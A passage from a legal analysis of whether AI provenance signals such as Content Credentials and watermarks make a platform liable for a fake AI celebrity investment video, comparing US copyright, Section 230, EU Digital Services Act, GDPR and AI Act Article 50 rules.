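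*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) arose from lawsuits over music recordings on YouTube and medical textbooks on Cyando, a file-hosting platform. The same court held that a platform loses the exemption only if it knows or is aware of specific illegal acts by its users. It does not have that knowledge just because it automatically indexes uploads, offers a search function or recommends videos. The platform must also be able to tell from a notice that removing the content is compatible with freedom of expression.

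The judges were applying older EU copyright rules, but the Digital Services Act has since extended much of their reasoning to illegal content in general. Recital 22, which is not binding but guides how the act is read, repeats the point about indexing, search and recommendation. It adds that a host does not gain knowledge merely by being generally aware that people also use its service to store illegal content. Article 8, which is binding, bans any general duty to monitor content or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Neither provision helps a host that has found specific illegal content, whether or not it was looking for it.

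### The singer clip under both tests

Under the US rulings, a copyright owner would have to prove that the platform was aware of facts about this upload that would make it obvious to an ordinary person that:

- the clip copies a protected work,
- the owner did not license the copying, and
- fair use does not excuse it.

Suppose the soundtrack copies one of the singer's recordings. The credential establishes none of the three points, and it is misleading on the first. The code for pure AI output suggests that the generator made everything in the file, so a platform that believed the credential would have less reason to suspect a copied recording. The code for mixed material would at least show that there was something to copy, but not whose it was.

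The US safe harbor does not cover the false endorsement, but a court could apply the safe harbor's red-flag knowledge test to it. The plaintiff's inference relies on the AI label, the famous face, the sales pitch and the uploader's lack of any connection to the singer. Red-flag knowledge requires the platform to be aware of these facts, and the credential provides only the AI label. No employee has watched the clip, so the platform is not aware of the rest unless other software has recognized the face and the pitch.

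If an employee sees the label and then watches the clip, the platform knows all of these facts, and the plaintiff's case is much stronger. But the 2025 Vimeo ruling is still an obstacle, because the employee would be estimating how often such endorsements are unauthorized. As long as some singers license synthetic performances, that estimate doesn't make it obvious that this clip is unauthorized.

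An EU court could more easily decide for the singer. A platform that has removed hundreds of fake celebrity investment videos knows what they look like, and a court might expect a diligent operator to use that experience. But that experience alone is close to the general awareness that recital 22 discounts, so the plaintiff would also need something in the clip, such as a guaranteed return that no honest investment could offer. That offer would give the platform good reason to see that the clip was illegal. The offer would be fraudulent even if the singer had agreed to the video, so the credential would add little.

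### What a signed record changes

The plaintiff's best reply is that none of these cases involved evidence as good as a signed record of origin. In CCBill, site owners chose their sites' names to attract customers. YouTube's estimates described the whole site, and the employees in the first Vimeo appeal might not have recognized the songs. A valid credential concerns one file, comes from a company with no obvious reason to exaggerate, and requires no musical knowledge to understand.

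Given this reply, the platform cannot dismiss the credential as general awareness or marketing. It cannot rely on section 512(m) either, because that section protects a platform that does not look for signs of infringement but does not entitle it to ignore facts it already has. In Shelter Capital, UMG wanted Veoh to search its site for on-screen credits, whereas the singer's lawyer would be relying on a record that the platform's own software has already read. A court that accepted this reply would probably find that the platform knew the clip was synthetic.

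Even then, the platform would not necessarily know the clip was unlawful. By the 2025 appeal, it was undisputed that Vimeo's employees knew the music was under copyright, and stronger evidence on that point would not have changed the result. The same limit applies to the singer clip. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of AI-made videos in which a celebrity recommends an investment lack the celebrity's permission, and that authentic ones always have it. If a well-calibrated classifier gives a 90% chance that the clip is synthetic, the chance that it is unauthorized is 63%. A perfect credential raises this to 70%. No origin signal can raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about permission. Courts have not said what percentage would be enough, but the YouTube estimates, which implied a figure above 54% for the whole site, were not enough to get Viacom a trial.

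The reply is much stronger when the platform also knows something that removes the doubt about permission. The 2025 Second Circuit opinion discusses an example from the court's 2016 ruling in *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes*. The defendant in that case knew that nobody had ever legally distributed Beatles songs online, which could support red-flag knowledge that any online copies of those songs on its servers were unlicensed. If a platform knew that the singer had never licensed a synthetic performance, the credential would matter a great deal, because without it the clip might be a genuine endorsement.

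Two of the rulings make this difficult. In Vimeo, the old EMI letter did not show that EMI had granted no licenses since, and an old statement by the singer would have the same weakness. In Shelter Capital, Disney's chief executive had emailed a Veoh investor to say that *Cinderella III* and episodes of *Lost* were on the site without permission. The Ninth Circuit thought the email might have been a red flag if it had come from a third party. But Disney owned the copyrights, so its email had to meet the formal requirements for a notice, and it did not. So in a copyright case, a newspaper report that the singer refuses all AI licensing could be better evidence of the platform's knowledge than an informal letter from the singer.

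A credential that includes the user's prompt could also come close. If the user asked for a video that would make people believe the singer really recommends the investment, the platform would have something like an admission about this one clip. CCBill's reason for ignoring the site names would not apply, because the user wrote the prompt for a machine, with no audience to impress. A satirist might conceivably type the same request, but probably would not post the result with a link for sending money.

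## The case that knowledge no longer decides

Lawyers who take the third position think the first two rely on an outdated assumption, that the outcome depends on what the platform knew about the singer clip. They argue that a platform in the United States can now leave up an upload it knows is unlawful and, in many cases, owe nothing. They also argue that a platform in the EU can lose its exemption without knowing anything about the upload. If they are right on both points, it makes little difference whether Content Credentials give a platform knowledge.

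### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of customers, some of whom used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download music illegally. A monitoring company told Cox about more than 160,000 suspected instances, according to the summary in Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts. Sony Music and other copyright owners thought this was far too little and sued in 2018.

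According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), Cox could not use the safe harbor because an earlier ruling had found that it lacked a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers. A jury then found Cox liable for both kinds of secondary copyright infringement and awarded $1 billion.

Vicarious liability applies to a business that profits directly from infringement and could have stopped it, whether or not it knew. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, threw out this part of the verdict because Cox's customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. Lower courts had long understood contributory infringement to mean knowingly and materially contributing to someone else's infringement. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict on that claim because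 Cox kept serving particular customers after learning that they infringed.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that contributory infringement requires intent, and that a copyright owner can prove intent in only two ways:

- The defendant induced the infringement. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held a distributor of file-sharing software liable because it had actively encouraged infringement, for example by marketing itself to users of Napster.
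- The defendant's service is "tailored to" infringement. *Observations on Cox v. Sony*, a commentary, points out that the phrase seems to be new. The Court defined such a service as one "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses". The idea goes back to *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Court declined to hold the maker of a video recorder liable because many buyers used it lawfully.

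Cox had not encouraged anyone to pirate music, and internet access has lawful uses. Thomas wrote that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient" to show intent (quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*). In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, law professor Tyler Ochoa writes that the majority seemingly rejected a standard that the appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

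If the singer clip's soundtrack copies a recording, a contributory claim would be very hard to win on knowledge alone. The recording's owner could prove that the platform read the credential, that an employee recognized the song, and even that the uploader admitted the copying in the caption. None of this would show that the platform encouraged the copying or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

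### What is left of the safe harbor

The record labels objected that companies would have no reason to accept the safe harbor's conditions if they faced no liability for ignoring infringement.

Thomas replied that the safe harbor "merely creates new defenses", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Congress also wrote that a company's failure to qualify "shall not bear adversely upon" its other defenses. A company can therefore break every condition of the safe harbor and still win if the copyright owner can't prove infringement under the ordinary rules.

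Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's reasoning. She argued that the Court's older cases had left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, and that Cox escaped liability only because it lacked the intent to help its users infringe. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, internet providers face no realistic prospect of secondary liability, "regardless of what they know about their users' activity". According to Mass Law Blog, she also pointed out that Cox's own lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would not "do anything at all" under this rule. The blog concludes that a provider with clear red-flag knowledge of a specific infringing file can apparently ignore it.

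That conclusion is probably right about contributory claims, though a plaintiff would try to limit the Cox ruling to internet service providers. A video platform stores the infringing file on its own servers and could delete it in seconds, so its contribution is much more specific than Cox's. But the majority did not recognize a third route to liability for specific contributions. The Congressional Research Service also expects the ruling to affect disputes over works shared on social media.

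But Sotomayor's objection was about internet providers, and it is less persuasive for platforms. Cox escaped vicarious liability because of its flat fee, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. A video platform that sells advertising earns more when more people watch, and it can remove any video it likes. Suppose the platform ran advertisements before the singer clip. The lawsuit over the copied recording might then go as follows:

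1. The owner of the recording proves that the uploader infringed.
2. The owner proves that the platform profited directly from the infringement and could have stopped it. Knowledge is irrelevant to this step.
3. The platform invokes the safe harbor.
4. The owner replies that the platform knew the clip was infringing, or knew facts that made this obvious, and did not remove it.

Step 4 is the dispute over red flags from the YouTube and Vimeo cases. The platform might also lose the safe harbor at step 3, because the statute withdraws it from platforms that profit from infringement they can control. But the Second Circuit held in the YouTube case that this control requires something more than the ability to delete a file. A platform could therefore be vicariously liable and still qualify for the safe harbor, and its knowledge would then decide the outcome.

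The platform could also face a claim for direct infringement, on the theory that it copied or performed the song itself. This claim requires no knowledge either, but US courts generally ask whether the defendant did something more deliberate than run a system that automatically carries out users' requests. The claim is stronger against a platform whose staff select and publish uploads, as LiveJournal's moderators did, than against one whose software stores every upload automatically.

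The safe harbor therefore still protects platforms, and they would be taking a considerable risk if they stopped removing files because of Cox. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each work if the infringement was willful. But Cox does change the order of the argument. Before 2026, the owner of the recording could use the platform's knowledge both to build the claim and to defeat the defense. Now the owner first needs a claim that does not depend on the platform's knowledge, and only then does it matter what the platform learned from the credential.

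### Section 230 and the singer's face

The singer cares more about the fake endorsement than about the soundtrack, and for the endorsement, US law had made a platform's knowledge largely irrelevant long before *Cox*. Section 230 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what another person posted. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit considered whether a platform loses this protection once it has been told about a post. An unknown person had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing on an AOL message board and listed Kenneth Zeran's home phone number as the contact. Zeran received many angry calls and complained to AOL, but similar posts kept appearing.

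The court ruled for AOL. It reasoned that if notice created liability, a platform would have to make a quick legal judgment about every complaint, and the safest choice would usually be to delete the post. The judges added that platforms would have a reason not to screen posts, because screening would give them knowledge. By the same reasoning, a platform that could be sued over what it learned from origin signals such as Content Credentials might prefer not to read them.

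Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Most US law on likeness and voice is state law, and the appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers it.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill*, the Ninth Circuit also interpreted "intellectual property" to mean only federal intellectual property. This defeated Perfect 10's California-law claim over the use of its models' likenesses, which it had brought alongside its copyright claims. The judges worried that state laws vary so much that a platform could never be sure which of them applied to it.

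The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a New York convenience store had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia news presenter, without her knowledge. The picture later appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating service. Hepp sued under a Pennsylvania statute that protects the commercial value of a person's name and likeness. Two of the three judges held that the exception covers state as well as federal laws. They noted that Congress had written "Federal" elsewhere in the same section when it meant only federal law. They also compared Hepp's right to a trademark, since both protect the value of an identity in advertising.

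The Third Circuit seems to have the better reading of the text, because "any law" is hard to confine to federal law. But the majority limited its holding to Pennsylvania's statute, and the result elsewhere can depend on how a state classifies the right. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre* (2023), a federal trial judge in New York treated that state's likeness law as a privacy law, so Section 230 protected the online retailers that a model had sued over the use of her picture.

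The singer's prospects therefore depend heavily on where the claim is heard. Many large platforms have their headquarters in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies and a state likeness claim over the clip would probably fail even if the platform's chief executive knew it was fake. The same claim could go forward in Pennsylvania.

### Fake investment advertisements in California

The case of the singer clip closely resembles a dispute that Meta is fighting in federal court in San Francisco. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how fraudsters allegedly ran advertisements using the likenesses of two Florida financial advisers, John Suddeth and Sara Perkins, to lure people into a scheme involving Pheton Holdings shares. The advisers argued that Meta profited from the advertisements and did too little to stop them.

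Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the original complaint in March 2026 because of Section 230. The advisers then dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation happened only inside encrypted WhatsApp group chats. Meta called the concession "fatal" and asked the judge on May 21 to end the case for good. The request was still pending in August.

Seeborg reached a different conclusion about Section 230 in a related case, *Bouck*. The judge held that it did not protect Meta, because the company's own AI tools for advertisers had generated the offending images and text. Section 230 covers material that somebody else provided, and a company that helps to create the material is partly its author. The case later failed for separate reasons under securities law.

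*Bouck* suggests a use for provenance data that does not depend on what the platform knew. If the platform's own generator had made the singer clip, the credential would normally name the platform as the signer. Even if nobody at the platform had ever read the credential, the singer's lawyer could use it to argue that the platform helped create the video, and the platform would have trouble denying that it signed the credential. This would not settle the matter, since the user wrote the prompt and a court might see the generator as a neutral tool. Still, the credential is better evidence of who made the video than of whether the video is unlawful.

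Some judges have also questioned whether a platform's recommendations count as somebody else's material. The Supreme Court declined to decide this in 2023. A year later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, and that Section 230 did not bar a claim based on them. A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" the app had recommended to her. The ruling is an exception in US law for now, but it resembles the approach European judges have since taken.

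### Control as a separate ground in the EU

On June 16, 2026, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided two French cases together, *WebGroup Czech Republic* and *Coyote System*. WebGroup, which runs pornographic websites, had challenged a French rule requiring such sites to verify visitors' ages. Coyote System, whose driving-assistance service lets drivers report what they see on the road, had challenged a rule allowing the authorities to stop such services from passing on reports of certain roadside checks.

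The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-188/24 and C-190/24* (2026) mostly concerns whether France may impose these rules on companies based in other EU countries, which it may do under certain conditions. The final part concerns the hosting exemption. According to the press release, a host can claim the exemption only if it has neither knowledge of nor control over the information it stores for users. A company has control, and is therefore not exempt, if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in which order of priority the service passes that information on. The judges added that even an exempt company can be prohibited from passing on certain reports, for reasons such as public security.

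In *AGCOM v. Google Ireland*, the judges had asked what Google learned when it examined its partners' channels. In *Coyote System*, they did not need to ask what the company had learned, because its control over the drivers' reports was enough.

Nearly every large video platform uses an algorithm to decide which videos each viewer sees first, and the press release's description of control fits an algorithmic feed quite well. On a broad reading, the platform would lose its exemption for the singer clip as soon as its software decided how widely to show it, even if the platform knew nothing about the clip and had read no credential.

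There are good reasons to read the ruling more narrowly:

- The holding in *YouTube and Cyando* that recommending videos does not amount to knowledge leaves room for a separate rule about control. But it would be almost pointless if every platform with recommendations had already lost its exemption through control.
- The Digital Services Act contains rules for the recommendation systems of online platforms, which it defines as a type of hosting service. The legislators evidently expected hosts to use such systems.
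- A driving service that decides whether a report reaches other drivers at all has more influence over it than a search engine that sorts results by date or relevance. The judges described an algorithm that determines the conditions and manner of distribution as well as the order.

Plain indexing and ordinary recommendations can probably still be neutral. It is much harder to say where neutrality ends, because a modern video feed does far more than sort by relevance.

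### The Frankfurt ruling against Meta

German judges gave the first prominent answer three months later. Finanzfluss is a German financial education business with 1.65 million YouTube subscribers. From 2024, advertisements on Facebook and Instagram imitated its name and logo, or used pictures of its founder, Thomas Kehl, to draw people into private chat groups where fraudsters offered them investments. Kehl said in an interview with Scheibchen (2026), *„Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher“*, that the fraudsters now use AI-generated videos and fake chats. One person Kehl spoke to had lost about €50,000.

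Finanzfluss reported more than a thousand advertisements from over 300 accounts. It sent nearly 260 of the reports in August 2024, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the content, according to the Reuters article *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Kehl and the company behind Finanzfluss sued Meta in 2025.

The Frankfurt Regional Court (Landgericht Frankfurt am Main) ruled against Meta on September 16, 2026, and announced the decision the next day. It ordered Meta to remove the advertisements, pay damages, and disclose details of the campaign, including Meta's revenue from it. Meta had argued that the Digital Services Act protected it because it lacked knowledge. The judges rejected this defense, citing the CJEU's June ruling. They reasoned that Meta, unlike a service that simply shows posts in chronological order, controls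 the content through its algorithms and advertising practices.

The ruling is not final, and Meta said that it disagreed and was considering its next steps. An appeal would ordinarily go to the Higher Regional Court in the same city, which took a different approach in a similar case about deepfake videos of the German doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen. As heise's *Doctor wins in court* reports, the higher court held that Meta must look for similar content itself once it knows about one deepfake, so the platform's duties still begin with knowledge.

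The court may not have needed to rely on Meta's control to reach its result for the advertisements that Finanzfluss had reported. A platform that takes 62 days to act on a valid notice has probably not acted expeditiously, so it could have lost the exemption for those advertisements under the ordinary knowledge rule. The court's reasoning about control matters most for advertisements that nobody had reported yet, which is also the singer's situation.

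How well the Frankfurt reasoning applies to the singer clip depends on how the clip reached viewers. It would fit closely if the uploader had paid the platform to promote the clip, because a platform accepts money for an advertisement and uses its own systems to choose who sees it. With an ordinary upload, the platform's algorithm would still choose the audience, but the uploader would not have paid for promotion. The Court of Appeal in Warsaw has also ruled against Meta over paid advertising, in a dispute about fraudulent investment advertisements that used the likeness of the Polish businessman Rafał Brzoska. The court rejected Meta's claim to be a mere "safe harbour", according to XYZ.pl's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta's advertising model*.

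Johnson (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* that the Frankfurt standard is unworkable. In Johnson's view, ranking algorithms run automatically, so treating ranking as evidence of knowledge would in effect require platforms to know about all the illegal content on their services. Platforms might respond by giving up targeted advertising, which would hurt small businesses, while the fraudsters would go unpunished.

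This criticism partly misses the court's point, because the judges treated control as a separate reason to deny the exemption and did not infer that Meta knew about the advertisements. Johnson's practical objection is stronger. A platform can avoid knowledge-based liability by removing what it knows to be illegal, but it can't remove illegal advertisements that it has not found. If the Frankfurt reasoning survives, platforms would have to invest more in detection or show fewer advertisements from unverified advertisers. That might be acceptable for the sake of investment fraud victims, but it is much less attractive for ordinary uploads, where stricter screening would also catch parody and criticism.

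### Duties that apply before publication

Data-protection law can make a platform responsible even earlier. In 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian online marketplace, that falsely stated a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia Digital, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

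Russmedia had done well by the usual standards of notice and removal. The Romanian appeal court treated it as a mere host and reversed an award of €7,000 against it. The woman appealed again, and the Romanian judges asked the CJEU for guidance. The CJEU held that Russmedia, as the marketplace operator, was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to its December 2 press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). Because the advertisement reached the public only through the marketplace, the operator shared responsibility for the data even though a user had written the text.

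The judges set out what a marketplace must do with sensitive data, a category that includes information about a person's sex life:

1. It must identify advertisements that contain such data before it publishes them.
2. It must check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe.
3. If not, it must refuse the advertisement, unless the advertiser shows that the person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies.

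The marketplace must also take measures to stop others from copying these advertisements, and it can't avoid any of these duties by relying on the hosting exemption.

Russmedia is the strongest European support for the third position because, under the ruling, neither ignorance nor quick removal is enough to protect a platform. The ruling also makes consent relevant, and a credential normally does not record consent. The falsity of the statement about the woman did not help the company, so a platform could hardly argue that a synthetic sexual video falls outside the rule because the events in it never happened.

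The ruling probably does not impose the same checks on the singer clip, because a recommendation to buy an investment does not ordinarily reveal anything about the singer's health, religion, sex life or other sensitive matters. The case also concerned advertisements on a marketplace, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary posts on social media. In practice, the duties also conflict to some degree with the ban on general monitoring, since a marketplace can hardly find the sensitive advertisements without screening all of them.

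When synthetic videos contain sensitive data, provenance data could help a platform decide which uploads to examine first, but the platform would still need to establish the uploader's identity or the subject's consent. Some newer statutes require large platforms to read provenance data regardless of what they know about a file, but mainly to inform viewers.

EU copyright law had already moved in a similar direction for music. Under Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, large video-sharing platforms are responsible for protected works that users upload, and the hosting exemption does not cover that responsibility. A platform without a license must show that it made its best efforts to obtain one and to block works that rights holders have identified, and that it acts quickly on notices. If the singer clip contains a copied song, a large platform's defense would therefore depend mainly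 on these efforts, and it would hardly matter that the credential does not mention the song.

### Where knowledge comes back

Even against a platform without the EU exemption, the singer needs a claim under national law, which often depends on knowledge or fault. In a case like the one in Frankfurt, the available claims include those for violating a person's rights in their name and image (Schebitz, 2026, *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung*). Under the German civil code, damages for violating such rights require intent or negligence. German courts have traditionally held a host responsible for a user's violation of someone's personality rights only after the host had received a sufficiently specific complaint and failed to act.

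The Frankfurt ruling may weaken that tradition, but a court hearing a damages claim would still have to decide whether the platform was careless about this clip. A credential that the platform had read and ignored would be at best weak evidence of carelessness.

In the US, knowledge also remains important in trademark law. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets celebrities sue over false endorsements. Because the act is federal, these claims have a reasonable chance of falling within Section 230's exception even in the Ninth Circuit, though courts may not treat every claim under the act as intellectual property. The Supreme Court held in *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982) that a supplier is responsible for trademark infringement if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. The Second Circuit applied this test to online marketplaces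 in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) and held that eBay needed to know which particular listings were counterfeit. General awareness that people sold fake Tiffany jewelry on the site was not enough.

Cox was a copyright case, and courts may or may not extend its narrow view of secondary liability to trademarks. Unless they do, a platform's knowledge of the specific clip could decide a false endorsement claim against it, so such a claim is perhaps the singer's most direct legal route in the US.

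Hepp's claim also depends on knowledge, because the Pennsylvania statute protects businesses that publish or distribute advertising material unless they had "actual knowledge of the unauthorized use" of the person's name or likeness. So even where Section 230 does not protect the platform, the singer would have to prove that the platform knew the use was unauthorized.

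## Whether "made by AI" tells a platform that permission is missing

Whether the singer sues over the fake endorsement or a record label sues over a copied song, the dispute about knowledge is mostly about permission. This is the first point on which the two sides disagree. Both accept that a good origin signal shows how somebody made the clip. Lawyers who think the platform is on notice say this helps a lot to show that the singer never agreed, while their opponents say it helps almost not at all.

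*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at Tencent, proposes judging every method of checking a file against one narrow claim at a time. The result also depends on the conditions of the check, such as which records the verifier can read and which issuers it trusts. A valid credential may come close to settling whether a model generated a video, but it may be no evidence that the person shown agreed to this use. A platform can therefore know a file's source without knowing whether its use was permitted.

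The table applies this test to five kinds of evidence a platform might have about the singer clip. Only the first three are origin signals. A likeness match is a finding that a face or voice in an upload belongs to a particular person.

| Evidence | What a positive result supports | Does it bear on consent, license or unlawfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | The type of source (such as pure AI output), the company that signed, the time, and any edits that supporting software recorded | Not in the minimum record; optional fields could hold a claim about permission |
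| Watermark | The content came from a particular generator, or from one of several that share the watermark | No |
| Classifier score | The file resembles the synthetic files the classifier learned from | No |
| Fingerprint match | The upload is the same as, or very close to, a listed file | Only if the list records it |
| Likeness match | A given person's face or voice appears in the upload | No, but it identifies somebody who could answer |

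Suppose a bank pays the singer to endorse a savings account, and with the singer's signed agreement, its advertising agency makes the video on the same generator the fraudster used. The bank's video and the fraudulent clip would have the same watermark, and their credentials would have the same source code and signer. Their classifier scores would be about the same, and a likeness match would find the same face in both. A result that is equally likely for licensed and unlicensed synthetic videos can't shift the odds between them. It can only rule out genuine footage, which is why even a perfect credential left so much doubt about the singer clip.

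Fingerprint matching can provide better evidence because people decide which files go on the list. Child-protection organizations share fingerprints of images that reviewers have identified as child sexual abuse material, so a match is direct evidence that an upload is illegal. Content ID, YouTube's fingerprinting system for copyrighted works, lets rights holders exempt channels they have licensed. A match on any other channel is therefore some evidence that the uploader has no license, though the uploader may have a defense such as fair use. But both systems need an earlier file to match, and the singer clip is new.

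### Could a credential record consent?

The core C2PA standard appears to have no dedicated assertion for the consent of a person shown in a file. The Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate body that writes extensions to the standard, has published several assertions that come closer.

Its identity assertion lets a named person or organization sign a statement of their role in a file, such as creator, editor or sponsor. The singer could in principle sign one for the bank's advertisement, which would be very good evidence that the singer had approved it. Its metadata assertion can include fields that picture agencies already use, such as the status of a "model release", the agreement by which a person allows others to use a picture of them. But whoever prepares the file fills in that field, so it is only as reliable as that person. A third extension records whether others may use the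 file to train AI models, but not whether they may use the face in the video.

These tools could help a platform clear authorized videos, but they are much less useful for catching unauthorized ones, because a missing signature means little if hardly anyone signs. If 95% of licensed synthetic endorsements carried the performer's signature, finding none would make the odds that a clip was licensed 20 times lower. If only 1% did, the odds would barely change. A plaintiff's inference from a missing signature to missing permission would be much stronger if performers and advertisers routinely signed, and some of them will probably want to. Until then, a platform that treated unsigned synthetic performances as unauthorized would often be wrong.

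European rules also discourage generators from putting personal information in the marks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the marks the EU now requires focus on how the content was made, "not on who created the content", and that companies should not process information about the creator to mark content. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies that add richer metadata should leave out privacy-sensitive details. If a user asks to include some, the company should preferably store them apart from the AI marking. Platforms in Europe will therefore probably see few credentials that contain the user's prompt, though a prompt with the singer's name in it would have been the plaintiff's best evidence.

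### Sexual images of real people

AI origin is much stronger evidence of unlawfulness when the image is a sexual one of an identifiable adult. A stranger who finds a genuine sexual photograph online can't tell whether the person in it posted it willingly, as many people do. But few people agree to have a model generate such an image of them, although some adult performers license digital versions of themselves. So a platform that knows an image is sexual and synthetic and shows a particular real person knows that permission is probably missing, even if it knows nothing about the law.

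The credential supplies only one of those three facts. A synthetic image may show somebody who does not exist, in which case no one's consent is missing. The credential's source-type code helps a little, since the code for real material that a model has altered suggests that the image began as a photograph of someone.

Lack of consent is also part of the legal definitions. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US federal statute, makes it a crime to publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without that person's consent. Further conditions apply, including that the publication causes harm or is intended to. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize similar conduct, again only if the person did not consent and serious harm is likely. US platforms must also act quickly on a valid removal request. Until they receive one, the AI mark considerably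 narrows the question of consent but doesn't settle it.

Permission is irrelevant to sexual images of minors, because nobody can give it. US federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from an image of a real minor engaged in sexual conduct, or if somebody has altered it to show an identifiable minor. The EU definition of child pornography includes realistic images. A moderator who sees such an image knows enough to recognize it as illegal, and it hardly matters which tool produced it.

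The lawyers who say the platform is on notice are therefore right about the result in these cases, but the platform's knowledge comes from what the image shows, not from how it was made. In the US, proof that AI made an image can help a defendant. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual images, partly because making them involved no real child. That argument is little help to a platform, which must report an apparent violation once it has actual knowledge of it and need not resolve the constitutional question first.

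### Article 50 since August 2026

The EU's AI Act makes origin signals a legal requirement and creates a case in which AI origin and illegality may overlap. Article 50, which took effect on August 2, 2026, gives separate duties to providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that offer a generator under their own name, must ensure that its output carries a machine-readable mark that others can detect. Deployers, who use an AI system professionally, must tell viewers when an image, recording or video is a deep fake. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, generators on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to start marking. Fines for either group can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

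The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how providers can meet the marking duty. Its drafters accept that no single technique is currently good enough for content that people can share online, so companies that sign the code must apply two:

1. They record in the file's metadata that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, then sign and time-stamp the record so that tampering is evident.
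2. They embed an imperceptible watermark in the content, as a backup for the metadata.

IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news organizations, thinks C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code does not name it. The code is voluntary, and providers can comply with the AI Act in other ways. But the European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the part on marking.

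A platform can't read a watermark without the right decoder, but the code should gradually remove that excuse. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's side-by-side comparison of the texts, reports that signatories must generally make detection available free of charge and must have a way for their detection tools to work together by February 2, 2027.

None of this makes the platform responsible for the marks. The European Commission says in its guidelines that a platform that only passes on other people's AI content is not a deployer, because it has no authority over how they used the AI system. The Commission "strongly encouraged" such platforms to preserve marks and help people detect synthetic content. Adding a label does not make a platform a deployer either. A platform is a provider if it offers its own generator, and a deployer if it uses AI for its own purposes, for example in its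 marketing.

Very large platforms have a separate reason to read provenance marks. The Digital Services Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including disinformation, and lists prominent markings on realistic fakes as one possible measure. This duty concerns the service as a whole, so it does not require a platform to find out whether the person imitated in a particular video agreed to it.

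### Is an unlabeled deep fake "illegal content"?

The deployer's duty to label could still affect the platform indirectly. Article 3(h) of the Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that, "in itself or in relation to an activity", fails to comply with EU law or the law of a member state. The duty to label deep fakes is EU law. If a missing label makes a video illegal content, a platform could know that the video is illegal without knowing anything about consent.

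In a May draft of its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) wrote that unmarked deep fakes "may be considered illegal content" if they did not comply with Article 50. The law firm Covington (2026) listed this as a takeaway. The final version, from July, omits the sentence. Whether such deep fakes are illegal content remains unsettled, because the guidelines are not binding and the definition of illegal content in Article 3(h) has not changed.

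There is a decent argument on each side:

- The definition is very broad, and recital 12 of the Digital Services Act gives the sale of non-compliant products as an example of illegal content. A professional's deep fake without its label looks rather like a product without its required safety marking.
- Article 50(4) regulates what the deployer does, not what the video contains. The identical file might be perfectly legal if a hobbyist had made it, or if the deployer had put the label next to it instead of inside it.

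The first argument seems better on the text, because the phrase "in relation to an activity" covers information that is illegal only because of what someone is doing with it. But the second explains why a platform will seldom know that it is looking at a breach. It would need to know all of the following:

- A model generated or altered the video on or after August 2, 2026. Deep fakes made earlier do not need labels. The credential is useful here, because it records the time of creation.
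- The video resembles a realistic person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic to the people likely to see it. Somebody usually has to watch the video to decide this.
- The person who used the AI system did so professionally. The file does not show this.
- That person, or someone acting for them, published the video without the label. A fan who copies an agency's deep fake and reposts it is only passing it on and has no duty under Article 50.
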